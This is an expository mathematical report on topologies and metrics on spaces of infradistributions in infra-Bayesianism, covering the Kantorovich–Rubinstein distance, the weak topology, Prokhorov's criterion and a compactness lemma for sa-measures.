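# Topologies, metrics and compactness on spaces of infradistributions

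## Infradistributions and the reasons their space needs a topology

An infradistribution generalises a probability distribution to cases where the evidence does not single out one distribution. It consists of a set of candidates, and the value it gives to a payoff is the lowest expected value that any candidate gives. Infradistributions are the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, began publishing in 2020. The theory's results on priors, optimal policies and learning all depend on a notion of closeness between infradistributions, which takes some work to define.

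The theory responds to a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts from a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of the environment, and the usual guarantees assume that the true one is on the list. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), object that this assumption fails whenever the environment is more complex than the learner, as it must be when the environment contains the learner. They propose hypotheses that describe the environment only in part. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" fixes half of the bits in an infinite sequence and leaves the other half open.

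Appel and Kosoy published the basic theory in August 2020, for outcomes that range over a compact space (a term explained below). In December 2020 they extended it to a much wider class of spaces and added a theory of distance between infradistributions. They now recommend that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which deals mainly with sets of probability distributions, because the notation in their own introduction is obsolete.

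### The worst-case expectation

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and all that anyone knows of its contents is that between 20 and 50 of them are red. Someone draws a ball. Write 1 for the outcome "red" and 0 for the outcome "black", so that the probability p of outcome 1 lies somewhere in [0.2, 0.5]. A function f assigns a payoff to each outcome, and for a known p its expected value would be (1 − p)f(0) + p f(1). The infradistribution for this urn takes the worst p in the range:

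h(f) = the minimum of (1 − p)f(0) + p f(1) over all p in [0.2, 0.5].

A bet that pays 1 on red and nothing on black has its lowest expected value when p = 0.2, so h assigns it 0.2. The opposite bet, which pays 1 on black, has its lowest expected value when p = 0.5, so h assigns it 0.5. The two bets together always pay 1, so h assigns the pair 1, which is more than 0.2 + 0.5. This can't happen with a single probability distribution, because the expected values of two bets then add up to the expected value of the pair. The function h is concave, which means that it assigns a mixture of two payoff functions at least the corresponding mixture of their values.

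Different sets of candidates can produce the same h. The expected value is linear in p, so its minimum over the interval is always reached at an endpoint, and the two candidates p = 0.2 and p = 0.5 alone give the same h as the full interval. The interval without its endpoints also gives the same h if h is defined with the infimum (the greatest lower bound) instead of the minimum. Two hypotheses that agree on the value of every payoff function ought to count as one, so the theory uses a single representative set for each h. This set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. For the urn, it is the full interval with its endpoints.

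### a-measures and infradistributions

The theory needs more than sets of probability distributions, so it generalizes the distributions in two ways. First, it uses measures, which assign non-negative weights to sets of outcomes as probability distributions do, but whose total weight need not be 1. The integral of f against a measure m is written m(f), which for two outcomes is m(0)f(0) + m(1)f(1). Second, it adds a constant. An a-measure is a pair (m, b) of a finite measure m and a number b ≥ 0, and it gives f the value m(f) + b. Its mass is the total weight λ = m(1), where 1 is the constant function, and b is called its b term. The b term is needed for consistent updating. Updating on an observation removes each measure's weight on the outcomes now excluded and adds to b the value those outcomes would have contributed. Diffractor and Vanessa show with a coin-guessing game that, without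 this term, an agent can become indifferent between two options that it ranked correctly before the coin landed.

An infradistribution in set form is a closed, convex set H of a-measures that meets three further conditions.

- H is upper-complete: whenever it contains (m, b), it also contains every (m, b′) with b′ > b. Points with a larger b term never lower the infimum, so their presence changes no value, and including all of them removes one more source of duplicate descriptions. To add them to a given set of a-measures is to take its upper completion.
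- H is normalised: the smallest b term in H is 0, and the smallest value of λ + b is 1. The effect is that the constant payoff 0 has value 0 and the constant payoff 1 has value 1.
- The measures m that occur in H form a relatively compact collection. Roughly, their masses stay bounded and their weight cannot drift off to infinity.

A minimal point of H is a point whose b term cannot decrease without the point leaving H. Only minimal points affect the values, since every other point of H is directly above one of them. In the urn example, H contains all pairs of a distribution with p in [0.2, 0.5] and a number b ≥ 0. Drawn on paper, H is a strip that extends upward without end from a line segment. That segment, where b = 0, is the set of minimal points.

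An infradistribution is crisp if all its minimal points are probability distributions with b = 0. It carries the same information as a closed convex set of probability distributions, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls a credal set, a term from the older field of imprecise probability.

Infradistributions that are not crisp behave differently when payoffs change scale. Take as minimal points the fair distribution (weight 0.5 on each outcome, b = 0), the a-measure with weight 0.1 on outcome 0, weight 0.7 on outcome 1 and b = 0.2, and all mixtures of the two. Then

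h(f) = min( 0.5 f(0) + 0.5 f(1), 0.1 f(0) + 0.7 f(1) + 0.2 ).

A payoff of 0.1 on outcome 0 and nothing on outcome 1 has value 0.05, which comes from the fair distribution. Multiplying the payoff by ten raises the value only to 0.3, because the second a-measure, with its fixed 0.2, now gives the lower value. A crisp infradistribution would have multiplied the value by ten.

The August 2020 version of the theory used a larger class of pairs, called sa-measures. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which m may be signed, meaning it may give negative weight to some outcomes, provided that b is at least as large as the total negative mass. For example, weight −0.3 on outcome 0, weight 0.5 on outcome 1 and b = 0.3 make an sa-measure. Its value is never negative for payoffs between 0 and 1, since the lowest value, for a payoff of 1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1, is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. Upper completion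 in that version meant adding every sa-measure to every point of the set. In December, Appel and Kosoy allowed all bounded continuous payoff functions, and a payoff of 10 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1 gives the same pair a value of −2.7. Signed measures then serve no purpose, and upper completion reduces to raising the b term. This report uses the December convention from here on.

The same object has a second description, as a rule that assigns a number to each payoff function. The expectation functional of H is

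h(f) = the infimum of m(f) + b over all (m, b) in H,

for every bounded continuous function f on the space X of outcomes. An infradistribution in functional form is a functional h with five properties. It is monotone: a payoff function that is higher everywhere never has a lower value. It is concave, and it is normalised, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. It is Lipschitz, so that some constant L exists for which a change of at most δ in every payoff changes the value by at most Lδ. And it has compact almost-support, a condition that makes payoffs far out in a non-compact space matter arbitrarily little, and that holds automatically when X is compact.

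Appel and Kosoy proved that the two descriptions match one to one. The formula above gives h from H, and its inverse recovers H as the set of all a-measures (m, b) such that m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. Two natural ways to measure the distance between infradistributions are therefore to compare the sets H and H′ geometrically or to compare h(f) and h′(f) across payoff functions f. In a satisfactory theory, the two should give compatible answers.

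### Distance, limits and compactness

A topology on a set specifies which of its subsets are open. This determines which functions on the set are continuous and which sequences converge. In practice, most topologies come from a metric, which assigns a distance to any two points. A subset is then open if each of its points is the center of some ball contained in the subset.

The hypotheses "the share of red balls lies between a and b", one for each closed interval [a, b] inside [0, 1], form a convenient example of a space in which each point is an interval. A metric must be symmetric, be zero exactly when the two points are identical, and satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never greater than the total distance through a third. The larger of |a − a′| and |b − b′| is a metric on the intervals. Under this metric, the distance between [0.2, 0.5]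 and [0.25, 0.5] is 0.05. The difference between the values of the bet on red under two hypotheses is not a metric, because the bet has value 0.2 under both [0.2, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.9], which would put two different hypotheses at distance zero.

A sequence converges to a point when the distance between its terms and the point shrinks to zero. The intervals [0.2, 0.5 + 1/n] converge to [0.2, 0.5], since their distance from it is 1/n. A sequence that alternates between [0.2, 0.5] and [0.3, 0.5] does not converge.

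A space is complete if every Cauchy sequence, meaning a sequence whose members eventually all stay arbitrarily close to one another, converges to a point of the space. The space of all closed intervals inside [0, 1] is complete. It is no longer complete if we remove the intervals of length zero to keep only the hypotheses with some ambiguity. The intervals [0.2, 0.2 + 1/n] still form a Cauchy sequence, but their limit is the exact probability 0.2, which is no longer in the space.

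Compactness is a stronger property. A metric space is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. In the alternating sequence above, every second member is the same interval, so those members form a convergent subsequence. The space of all closed intervals inside [0, 1] is compact. The real line is complete but not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges. Compactness is useful mainly because a continuous real-valued function on a non-empty compact space attains a maximum and a minimum. On a space that is not compact, the function may approach a bound without reaching it, as f(x) = x approaches 1 on the numbers from 0 up to but excluding 1.

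A set is relatively compact if it lies inside a compact set. In a metric space, this means that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a point of the surrounding space, which may lie outside the set. Within the real line, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 are relatively compact, but the whole numbers are not. For the measures in an infradistribution, relative compactness rules out mass that grows without limit and mass that moves off to infinity. The multiples cμ of a fixed distribution μ, with c arbitrarily large, fail in the first way. The distributions that place all their weight on the number n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, fail in the second way, although each has mass 1.

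A Polish space is a topological space that has a countable dense subset (a list of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point) and whose topology is induced by some complete metric. The real line is Polish, since the fractions form a countable dense subset and the usual metric is complete. The open interval (0, 1) is also Polish. Its usual metric is incomplete, but the metric |ln(x/(1 − x)) − ln(y/(1 − y))| is complete, because it stretches the interval to the whole line, and it leaves the open sets unchanged. The real numbers with every two distinct points at distance 1 are not a Polish space. That metric is complete, but a dense subset would have to contain every point, and the real numbers are uncountable.

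### What a topology on infradistributions has to provide

A topology on the space of infradistributions should provide measurable sets of hypotheses, so that one can place a prior on them. It should also keep limits of infradistributions within the space, guarantee that optimal policies exist, and make it possible to approximate a complicated hypothesis by simpler ones.

A prior over a countable list of hypotheses is just a list of weights and needs no topology. The interval hypotheses, however, form a continuum, so a prior over them is a probability distribution on the triangle of pairs (a, b) with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1. It assigns probabilities to sets of hypotheses, such as the set with b < 0.3. Mathematicians define a spread-out distribution, such as the uniform one, on the Borel sets rather than on every subset. The Borel sets come from the open sets by repeated complements and countable unions,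 so the choice of topology determines which events the prior assigns probabilities to. The value of a payoff f under the prior is an average of h(f) over the hypotheses h. This average makes sense only if h(f) is a measurable function of h, which it is if h(f) varies continuously with h.

Limits matter because many constructions define an object as the limit of a sequence. For instance, a hypothesis about an endless stream of observations can be the limit of hypotheses about the first n observations as n grows. The obvious definition of convergence, by which hₙ converges to h if hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for every f, is too weak because it allows limits that are not infradistributions. Let the outcomes be the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, …, and let hₙ express the hypothesis that the outcome is at most n, with nothing further known. Then hₙ(f) is the smallest of f(0), …, f(n), and as n grows it tends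 to the infimum of f over all whole numbers. That limit is monotone, concave, normalised and Lipschitz, but it is not an infradistribution because its set of measures contains the distribution concentrated on n for every n, which is the runaway family described above. A better notion of distance has to keep the hₙ apart. This is reasonable because, for every n, the payoff that is −1 on outcome n + 1 and 0 elsewhere has value 0 under hₙ and value −1 under hₙ₊₁.

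An infra-Bayesian agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case expected payoff, where a policy is a rule that selects an action after each history of actions and observations. Such a policy may not exist. Suppose an agent may press a button once, pressing it on day n gives a payoff of 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it gives 0. Pressing on any given day is worse than pressing a day later, so no policy is optimal. The space of policies is compact under its natural topology, so a continuous payoff would have a maximum. The payoff here is not continuous, because "press on day n" converges to "never press" while the payoffs approach 1 and the payoff of the limit is 0. No topology on infradistributions could repair this example, in which the payoff jumps as a function of the history, so the theory also has to require continuous payoff functions. That requirement is not sufficient on its own.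 A hypothesis about an environment assigns to each policy an infradistribution over histories, which in turn assigns a value to the payoff function. This value depends continuously on the policy if nearby policies lead to nearby infradistributions and nearby infradistributions give nearby values. Both conditions presuppose a topology on the space of infradistributions.

Diffractor and Vanessa motivate the theory with the realistic case, in which a learner can hope only for the best approximation to the truth among its available hypotheses. "Best approximation" is meaningful only once we have defined which hypotheses are close. Approximation also matters for computation. A computer can store an interval with rational endpoints exactly, but generally not one with arbitrary real endpoints. Little is lost by using only rational endpoints, because such intervals can approximate any other interval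 as closely as we like. In richer spaces, the elements of a countable dense subset can approximate every other element in the same way.

Some of these demands favour a topology with many open sets, and others favour one with few. If every two distinct infradistributions were at distance 1, any function of an infradistribution would be continuous and the space would be complete. But only finite sets would be compact, no countable set would be dense, and a small change of policy would almost always produce a distant infradistribution. If instead the only open sets were the empty set and the whole space, every set would be compact and every assignment of infradistributions to policies would be continuous. But every sequence would converge to every infradistribution, and the value h(f) would not be continuous in h unless it were constant. A workable topology has to lie between these two. For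 ordinary probability distributions, the standard compromise is the weak topology, which on a Polish space comes from a metric known as the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. Appel and Kosoy set out to generalise this metric in December 2020.

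## Distance between measures and the weak topology

An infradistribution consists of measures with constants attached, so defining a distance between infradistributions requires a distance between measures. The two standard distances both compare the values that measures give to test functions, and they differ only in which test functions they use.

The total variation distance between two measures m and m′ on X is the supremum (the least upper bound) of |m(f) − m′(f)| over all continuous functions f with values in [−1, 1]. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, or KR distance, is the supremum of the same quantity over fewer functions. Here f must also be 1-Lipschitz, which means that |f(x) − f(y)| is never greater than the distance between x and y. The KR distance therefore depends on a metric on X, and it is never larger than total variation. (Many authors halve the total variation distance,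 so that two probability distributions are at most 1 apart.)

Point masses show how the two distances differ. The point mass at x, written δ at x, gives weight 1 to x and 0 to every other point, so its value for f is f(x). The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge to the point mass at 1 in KR distance but not in total variation. A continuous function may climb from −1 at 0.999 to 1 at 1, so the total variation distance between those two point masses is 2, as it is for any two different points. A 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most the distance between the points, so the KR distances to the point mass at 1 are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

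For two probability distributions on a space of diameter at most 2, the KR distance equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that weight must move to turn the first distribution into the second. For example, suppose the first distribution is uniform on the interval [0, 1] and the second is uniform on the hundred points 0.01, 0.02, …, 1. Moving the weight on each stretch of length 0.01 to its right-hand end moves it an average distance of 0.005. No smaller average is possible, because the test function f(x) = x has mean 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.505 under the second. The KR distance is therefore 0.005, while the total variation distance is 2.

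If X has finitely many points, all at distance 1 from one another, as with the urn of red and black balls, the KR and total variation distances have the same convergent sequences. Half of any function with values in [−1, 1] is 1-Lipschitz on such a space, so the KR distance is at least half the total variation distance.

### Closeness when no hypothesis is exactly true

Appel rejects total variation mainly because of the problem that motivates the whole theory, that of a learner whose hypotheses do not include the truth. He argues that convergence in total variation requires a perfect match somewhere in the hypothesis space. KR convergence requires only that some hypotheses come sufficiently close, and it allows errors that begin ever further in the future.

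An infinite sequence of coin tosses shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 1/√2, about 0.70711, and the learner considers every coin whose probability of heads is rational. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of heads converges to the coin's probability of heads. Two coins with different probabilities therefore give all their weight to disjoint sets of infinite sequences, and the total variation distance between them is 2. In total variation, the coin with probability 0.7071 is as far from the true coin as the coin with probability 0.1, and no other rational probability gives a smaller distance.

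For the KR distance, let two sequences be at distance 1/2ᵏ if they first differ at toss k. If the probabilities of two coins differ by ε, one can toss the coins jointly so that each pair of tosses disagrees with probability ε. The average distance between the two sequences is then at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε. The means of any 1-Lipschitz function under the two coins differ by at most this average distance, so the KR distance between the coins is at most ε. The coin with probability 0.7071 is within 0.00001 of the truth, and other rational coins are even closer.

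Total variation also has too few compact sets for the theory's purposes. Any two distinct point masses on [0, 1] are at distance 2 from each other, so only finite sets of point masses are compact, and no countable set of them is dense among them. In the KR distance, infinite sets of point masses can be compact, and some countable set of them is dense among them.

### The distance between pairs

An a-measure also has a b term, so its distance from another a-measure must take in both components. The natural choice is the sum

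d((m, b), (m′, b′)) = d(m, m′) + |b − b′|,

where d(m, m′) is the KR distance. The larger of the two numbers would give the same convergent sequences. A KR distance on pairs is also the basis on which *LBIT Proofs 6 Propositions 39 47*, an appendix to the December 2020 theory, compares whole sets of a-measures.

For example, consider the two a-measures from the non-crisp example in the previous section. The first is the fair distribution with b = 0, and the second has weights 0.1 on outcome 0 and 0.7 on outcome 1, with b = 0.2. Suppose the two outcomes are at distance 1. The measures differ by 0.4 on outcome 0 and by −0.2 on outcome 1. The best admissible test function is 1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1, so the KR distance is 0.4. The b terms differ by 0.2, so the total distance between the a-measures is 0.6.

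The distance between two a-measures limits how much a payoff's value can differ between them. If f has Lipschitz constant L and sup norm ‖f‖ (its largest absolute value), dividing f by the larger of L and ‖f‖ gives an admissible test function. The values m(f) + b and m′(f) + b′ therefore differ by at most max(1, L, ‖f‖) times the distance. In the example, the payoff that is −1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1 has values −0.5 and 0.1, which differ by the most this bound allows.

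### The weak topology

The weak topology on a space of measures on X is the coarsest topology in which m(f) is continuous in m for every bounded continuous function f. The definition does not use a metric on X. A sequence mₙ converges to m in this topology exactly when mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every such f.

The KR distance metrises the weak topology on the non-negative finite measures over a Polish space, meaning that it gives the same open sets. We go through the argument because one of its steps fails when negative weights are allowed.

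If non-negative measures mₙ converge to m in KR distance, then the bound from three paragraphs earlier gives mₙ(f) → m(f) for every bounded Lipschitz function f. But some bounded continuous functions are not Lipschitz, such as x^(1/4) on [0, 1], which has infinite slope at 0. *Pills of measure theory on Polish spaces* (Gigli, 2025) handles these functions by proving that every bounded continuous f is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded Lipschitz functions g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ …. For x^(1/4), gₖ(x) can be the smaller of x^(1/4) and kx.

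Since mₙ has no negative weights and gₖ ≤ f, mₙ(f) ≥ mₙ(gₖ). As n grows, mₙ(gₖ) tends to m(gₖ), so lim inf mₙ(f) ≥ m(gₖ) for every k. Since m(gₖ) rises to m(f) as k grows, lim inf mₙ(f) ≥ m(f). The same argument applied to −f gives lim sup mₙ(f) ≤ m(f). Therefore mₙ(f) converges to m(f), as weak convergence requires.

Conversely, suppose that mₙ(f) → m(f) for every bounded continuous f. KR convergence requires the differences mₙ(f) − m(f) to converge to 0 uniformly over all 1-Lipschitz test functions. If X is compact, this follows from the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, which gives, for any ε, a finite list of admissible test functions such that every other admissible one lies within ε of some function on the list. The differences converge uniformly on the list because it is finite. For the other functions, the additional error is at most ε times the combined mass of mₙ and m, which stays bounded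 because mₙ(1) converges to m(1).

On a space that is not compact, the same argument works if a single compact set contains nearly all the weight of every mₙ. Weakly convergent sequences of non-negative measures have this property, by a theorem of Prokhorov.

Other metrics also produce the weak topology, including the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. This distance between two probability distributions is the infimum of the r for which each distribution gives any set at most r more weight than the other gives to the points within r of that set. Gigli uses it to prove that the space of probability distributions on a Polish space is also Polish, and that the distributions with rational weights on finitely many points of a fixed countable dense set are dense in that space of distributions.

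### Prokhorov's criterion

A collection of measures is tight if for every ε > 0 there is a single compact set K such that every measure in the collection assigns mass less than ε outside K. By Prokhorov's criterion, a collection of non-negative measures on a Polish space X is relatively compact in the weak topology exactly when it is tight and its total masses are bounded. The bound on mass excludes the previous section's example of unlimited multiples of one distribution, and tightness excludes its example of point masses at ever larger whole numbers. If X is compact, K can be X itself, so every collection is tight and bounded mass is enough for relative compactness.

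*Weak and Weak\* Topologies* (Lyons, 2026) considers a weaker notion of convergence, in which measures on the real line are tested only with continuous functions that vanish at infinity. By the Banach–Alaoglu theorem, every sequence of probability measures then has a convergent subsequence, but the limit may have lost mass. For example, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … converge to the zero measure, because f(n) tends to 0 for every test function f. If a sequence of probability measures converges in this sense, its limit is a probability measure exactly when the sequence is tight.

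Gigli's proof that tightness suffices constructs the limit from restrictions to compact sets. Given a tight sequence of probability measures μₙ, one can choose compact sets K₁, K₂, … such that every μₙ assigns mass less than 1/i to the complement of Kᵢ. The restrictions of the μₙ to K₁ have bounded mass, so by Banach–Alaoglu some subsequence of them converges weakly. That subsequence has a further subsequence whose restrictions to K₂ converge, and so on. Taking the nth term of the nth subsequence gives a diagonal sequence whose restrictions to each Kᵢ converge weakly to a measure νᵢ. By the choice of the Kᵢ, the total variation distance between νᵢ and νⱼ is at most 1/i + 1/j, so the νᵢ form a Cauchy sequence in total variation. Although total variation is a poor measure of closeness between hypotheses, the finite signed measures are complete in it. The νᵢ therefore have a limit ν, and the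 diagonal sequence converges weakly to ν.

The result for probability measures extends to measures of bounded mass. Any sequence of measures with bounded masses has a subsequence whose masses converge. If the masses converge to 0, the measures in the subsequence converge to the zero measure. Otherwise, one can divide each measure by its mass and apply the result for probability measures.

### Signed measures

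The August 2020 version of the theory needed signed measures because its sa-measures may have negative weights and its proofs rely on the Hahn–Banach theorem. That theorem gives a continuous linear functional that separates a closed convex set from any point outside it. It applies to vector spaces, and a vector space that contains all the finite measures also contains their differences, the signed measures.

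Every finite signed measure m has a unique decomposition m = m⁺ − m⁻ into two non-negative measures concentrated on disjoint sets. The positive mass of m is m⁺(1), its negative mass is m⁻(1), and its total variation norm is their sum. Appel and Kosoy define m⁻ as a negative measure, so some signs in their formulas are reversed. The KR norm of m is its KR distance from the zero measure.

In the first published version of the August text, Appel and Kosoy equipped the signed measures with the KR norm. They wrongly treated that norm as equivalent to weak convergence and wrongly called the resulting space a Banach space, meaning a vector space that is complete in its norm.

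For the first, let X be the interval [0, 1] and let

mₙ = √n (δ at 1/n − δ at 0).

A 1-Lipschitz function changes by at most 1/n between 0 and 1/n, so the KR norm of mₙ is √n · 1/n = 1/√n, which tends to 0. But the continuous function x^(1/4) equals n^(−1/4) at 1/n and 0 at 0, so its integral against mₙ is √n · n^(−1/4) = n^(1/4), which grows without limit. The sequence therefore converges to zero in the KR norm but not weakly.

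The proof for non-negative measures fails for signed measures because the inequality mₙ(f) ≥ mₙ(gₖ) follows from f ≥ gₖ only if mₙ has no negative weights. When a signed measure has large opposite weights at neighbouring points, its value on f depends on the local slope of f, which can be unbounded for a continuous function.

A reader raised this problem in the comments, with the cube root as the example, as an objection to the first proposition in the text. By that proposition, every continuous payoff function f with values in [0, 1] yields a continuous functional (m, b) ↦ m(f) + b. In the KR norm this holds only for Lipschitz f. A linear functional φ that is continuous in this norm changes by at most a constant times the distance from x to y when a point mass moves from x to y, so the function x ↦ φ(δ at x) must be Lipschitz. The total variation norm, by contrast, makes some functionals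 continuous that correspond to no continuous payoff, such as the weight that m gives to the single point 1. In the weak topology on a compact space, the continuous linear functionals on signed measures are exactly the integrals of continuous functions. Appel and Kosoy have since withdrawn the definition of the KR metric from the August text and now use the weak topology throughout, which makes the proposition true by definition.

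The second claim, completeness, fails because one can add up infinitely many pairs of opposite point masses that lie closer and closer together. Let

Sₙ = the sum over k = 1, …, n of (δ at 1/2ᵏ − δ at 1/2ᵏ + 1/4ᵏ).

The first pair lies at 0.5 and 0.75, the second at 0.25 and 0.3125, the third at 0.125 and 0.140625, and all the points are distinct. The kth pair has KR norm 1/4ᵏ. The sum of the pairs after the nth has KR norm at most 1/(3 · 4ⁿ), so the partial sums form a Cauchy sequence.

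Suppose the sums converged to a finite signed measure m. Then m(f) would be the limit of Sₙ(f) for every Lipschitz f. Let f be a spike of height 1 at the point 1/2ᵏ, narrow enough to vanish at all the other points in the list. The limit of Sₙ(f) is then 1, and narrowing the spike further shows that m gives weight exactly 1 to the point 1/2ᵏ. Since this holds for every k, the positive mass of m is infinite, which contradicts its finiteness. The Cauchy sequence therefore has no limit in the space.

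A general argument also shows that the KR norm is not complete on any space with distinct points arbitrarily close together. The total variation norm is complete, as Gigli proves, and is at least as large as the KR norm. If the KR norm were also complete, the bounded inverse theorem would give a constant C such that the total variation norm is at most C times the KR norm. No such C exists, because the difference between point masses at two distinct points has total variation norm 2, while its KR norm is arbitrarily small when the points are close enough.

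No metric yields the weak topology on all the signed measures over an infinite space, so replacing the KR norm with a better one would not help. A weak neighbourhood of the zero measure only restricts the integrals of finitely many functions. Because the space is infinite, some nonzero signed measure integrates all of these functions to 0, and so do all its multiples, however large. If a metric existed, we could therefore pick, for each n, a measure within distance 1/n of zero whose total variation norm is at least n. These measures would converge weakly to zero. But by the uniform boundedness principle, a weakly convergent sequence has bounded total variation norms, so no such metric exists. A similar restriction applies to the weak* topology on dual spaces, which Lyons calls metrisable whenever the original space is separable. In infinite dimensions, this is true only on norm-bounded sets.

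### What survives

The KR distance does metrise the weak topology on non-negative measures. *Completeness of the Space of Separable Measures in the Kantorovich-Rubinshteĭn Metric* (Kravchenko, 2024) proves that the space of separable measures on a metric space X is complete in this distance if and only if X is complete. The theorem must concern non-negative measures, since the sums Sₙ would otherwise be a counterexample.

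The KR distance also metrises the weak topology on any set of signed measures whose total variation norms have a common bound C, provided X is compact. Every continuous function f on X can then be approximated uniformly to within any ε > 0 by a Lipschitz function g, and replacing f by g changes the integral against any of these measures by at most Cε. Convergence of integrals for Lipschitz functions therefore implies convergence for all continuous functions. This argument does not cover the measures √n (δ at 1/n − δ at 0), because their total variation norms are 2√n, which is unbounded.

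Neither condition is enough alone. On the half-line [2, ∞), the signed measures (δ at n) − (δ at n + 1/n) all have total variation norm 2, and their KR norms 1/n tend to 0. But they do not converge weakly to 0, because a continuous function with a spike of height 1 at each whole number n, narrow enough to vanish at n + 1/n, has integral 1 under every one of them. Gigli gives an example where no metric yields the weak topology, even on the signed measures of total variation norm at most 1. On the whole numbers, a sequence of signed measures converges weakly exactly when it converges in total variation, by Schur's lemma. The two topologies still differ, because every weak neighbourhood of zero contains measures of total variation norm 1. If a metric yielded the weak topology, it would have the same convergent sequences as the total variation metric, and therefore the same open sets.

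### The compactness lemma for sa-measures

The b term of an sa-measure is always at least as large as its negative mass. A result from the August 2020 theory shows that this condition gives the bound that signed measures in general lack.

**Compactness lemma.** Let X be a compact metric space, and let Λ and B be non-negative numbers. The set of all sa-measures (m, b) with m⁺(1) ≤ Λ and b ≤ B is compact in the weak topology. Conversely, a set of sa-measures is not compact if m⁺(1) or b is unbounded on it.

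For the proof, let (mₙ, bₙ) be any sequence of sa-measures in the set. By definition mₙ⁻(1) ≤ bₙ, so the negative masses are at most B. The non-negative measures mₙ⁺ and mₙ⁻ thus have bounded masses on a compact space, so Prokhorov's criterion applies to each. After passing to a subsequence three times, mₙ⁺ converges weakly to some measure p, mₙ⁻ converges weakly to some measure q, and bₙ converges to some b ≤ B. Then mₙ converges weakly to m = p − q.

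We still have to check that the limit (m, b) belongs to the set. Positive and negative mass may cancel in the limit, so p and q need not be the positive and negative parts of m. For example, (δ at 1/n) − (δ at 0) has positive and negative mass 1 for every n but converges to the zero measure. We therefore express both masses through test functions. Over continuous functions f with values between 0 and 1, the supremum of m(f) is m⁺(1) and the infimum is −m⁻(1). The same holds for each mₙ, so mₙ(f) ≤ Λ and mₙ(f) + bₙ ≥ 0 for every such f. Weak convergence preserves both inequalities, so m(f) ≤ Λ and m(f) + b ≥ 0. The first gives m⁺(1) ≤ Λ and the second gives m⁻(1) ≤ b, so (m, b) is an sa-measure within the bounds.

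Every sequence in the set therefore has a subsequence that converges within the set. The total variation norms in the set are at most Λ + B, so the KR distance metrises the weak topology there. The set is therefore compact, because sequential compactness and compactness are equivalent in a metric space.

For the converse, if the b terms are unbounded, some sequence has bₙ growing to infinity, and no subsequence of it converges. If the b terms stay below B but the positive masses are unbounded, some sequence has mₙ⁺(1) growing to infinity. The total weight mₙ(1) is at least mₙ⁺(1) − B, so it also grows to infinity. No subsequence can then converge weakly, because mₙ(1) would have to converge along it.

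The bound on b excludes both of the earlier counterexamples. Turning √n (δ at 1/n − δ at 0) into an sa-measure requires a b term of at least √n, so only the members with n ≤ B² satisfy the bound. The sum Sₙ has negative mass n, so it needs a b term of at least n.

The sa-measures over a compact space are complete in the KR distance on pairs, although the signed measures are not. In a Cauchy sequence of sa-measures, the b terms are bounded, which bounds the negative masses. The total weights mₙ(1) are also bounded, so the positive masses are too. The whole sequence therefore lies in one of the lemma's compact sets and has a limit there. For the same reason, (m, b) ↦ m(f) + b is KR-continuous on the sa-measures for every continuous f, as the reader who found the error had suspected. The error concerned the surrounding vector space and had little effect on the objects the theory studies.

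Appel and Kosoy use the lemma to prove that minimal points exist. In the August version, a point of a closed set is minimal if it is not the sum of another point of the set and a nonzero sa-measure. For any point (m, b) of the set, let the points below it be the points (m′, b′) of the set that give (m, b) when some sa-measure (m*, b*) is added. Since b′ + b* = b and neither term is negative, b′ ≤ b. The negative masses of m′ and m* total at most b′ + b* = b, and m′(1) + m*(1) = m(1), so the positive mass of m′ is at most m⁺(1) + b. By the lemma, the points below (m, b) form a compact set. Descending chains of these points therefore have limits, and Zorn's lemma gives a minimal point below (m, b).

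All of this depends on X being compact. The point masses at successive whole numbers, each with b = 0, satisfy both bounds of the lemma but have no convergent subsequence. When Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to Polish spaces, they also had to require tightness.

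## Infradistributions over non-compact spaces

Counts and physical quantities often have no upper bound, so their natural outcome spaces are the whole numbers and the real line, neither of which is compact. An agent that starts with a compact space can also end up with a non-compact one after updating on an observation. Suppose the outcomes range over [0, 1] and the observation has probability ℓ(x) = x when the outcome is x. The remaining possible outcomes form (0, 1], which is not compact because it lacks 0, the limit of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ….

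In August 2020, Appel and Kosoy put the excluded point 0 back, because their definitions covered only compact spaces. This excludes some payoff functions for which the update makes sense. If f is the payoff when the observation occurs and g is the payoff when it does not, the update evaluates the combined payoff ℓ(x)f(x) + (1 − ℓ(x))g(x). For f(x) = sin(1/x) and a continuous g, the combination is continuous on all of [0, 1], because x sin(1/x) tends to 0, although f itself has no limit at 0. In December they therefore kept only the outcomes with ℓ(x) > 0. These form an open subset of a Polish space, which is always Polish. A complete metric for it is

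d(x, y) · min(1/ℓ(x), 1/ℓ(y)) + |1/ℓ(x) − 1/ℓ(y)|,

where d is a complete metric on the original space with values of at most 1. In the example, 1/n and 1/(n + 1) are more than 1 apart in the new metric, so 1, 1/2, 1/3, … is no longer a Cauchy sequence.

The August proofs use compactness in two ways that don't carry over to non-compact spaces. They rely on the compactness lemma for sa-measures, which fails because weight can now move off to infinity. They also assume that every continuous function is uniformly continuous, meaning that for each ε there is a δ such that any two points less than δ apart have values less than ε apart. On the real line, sin(x²) is bounded and continuous but not uniformly continuous, because its peaks and troughs get closer together as x grows.

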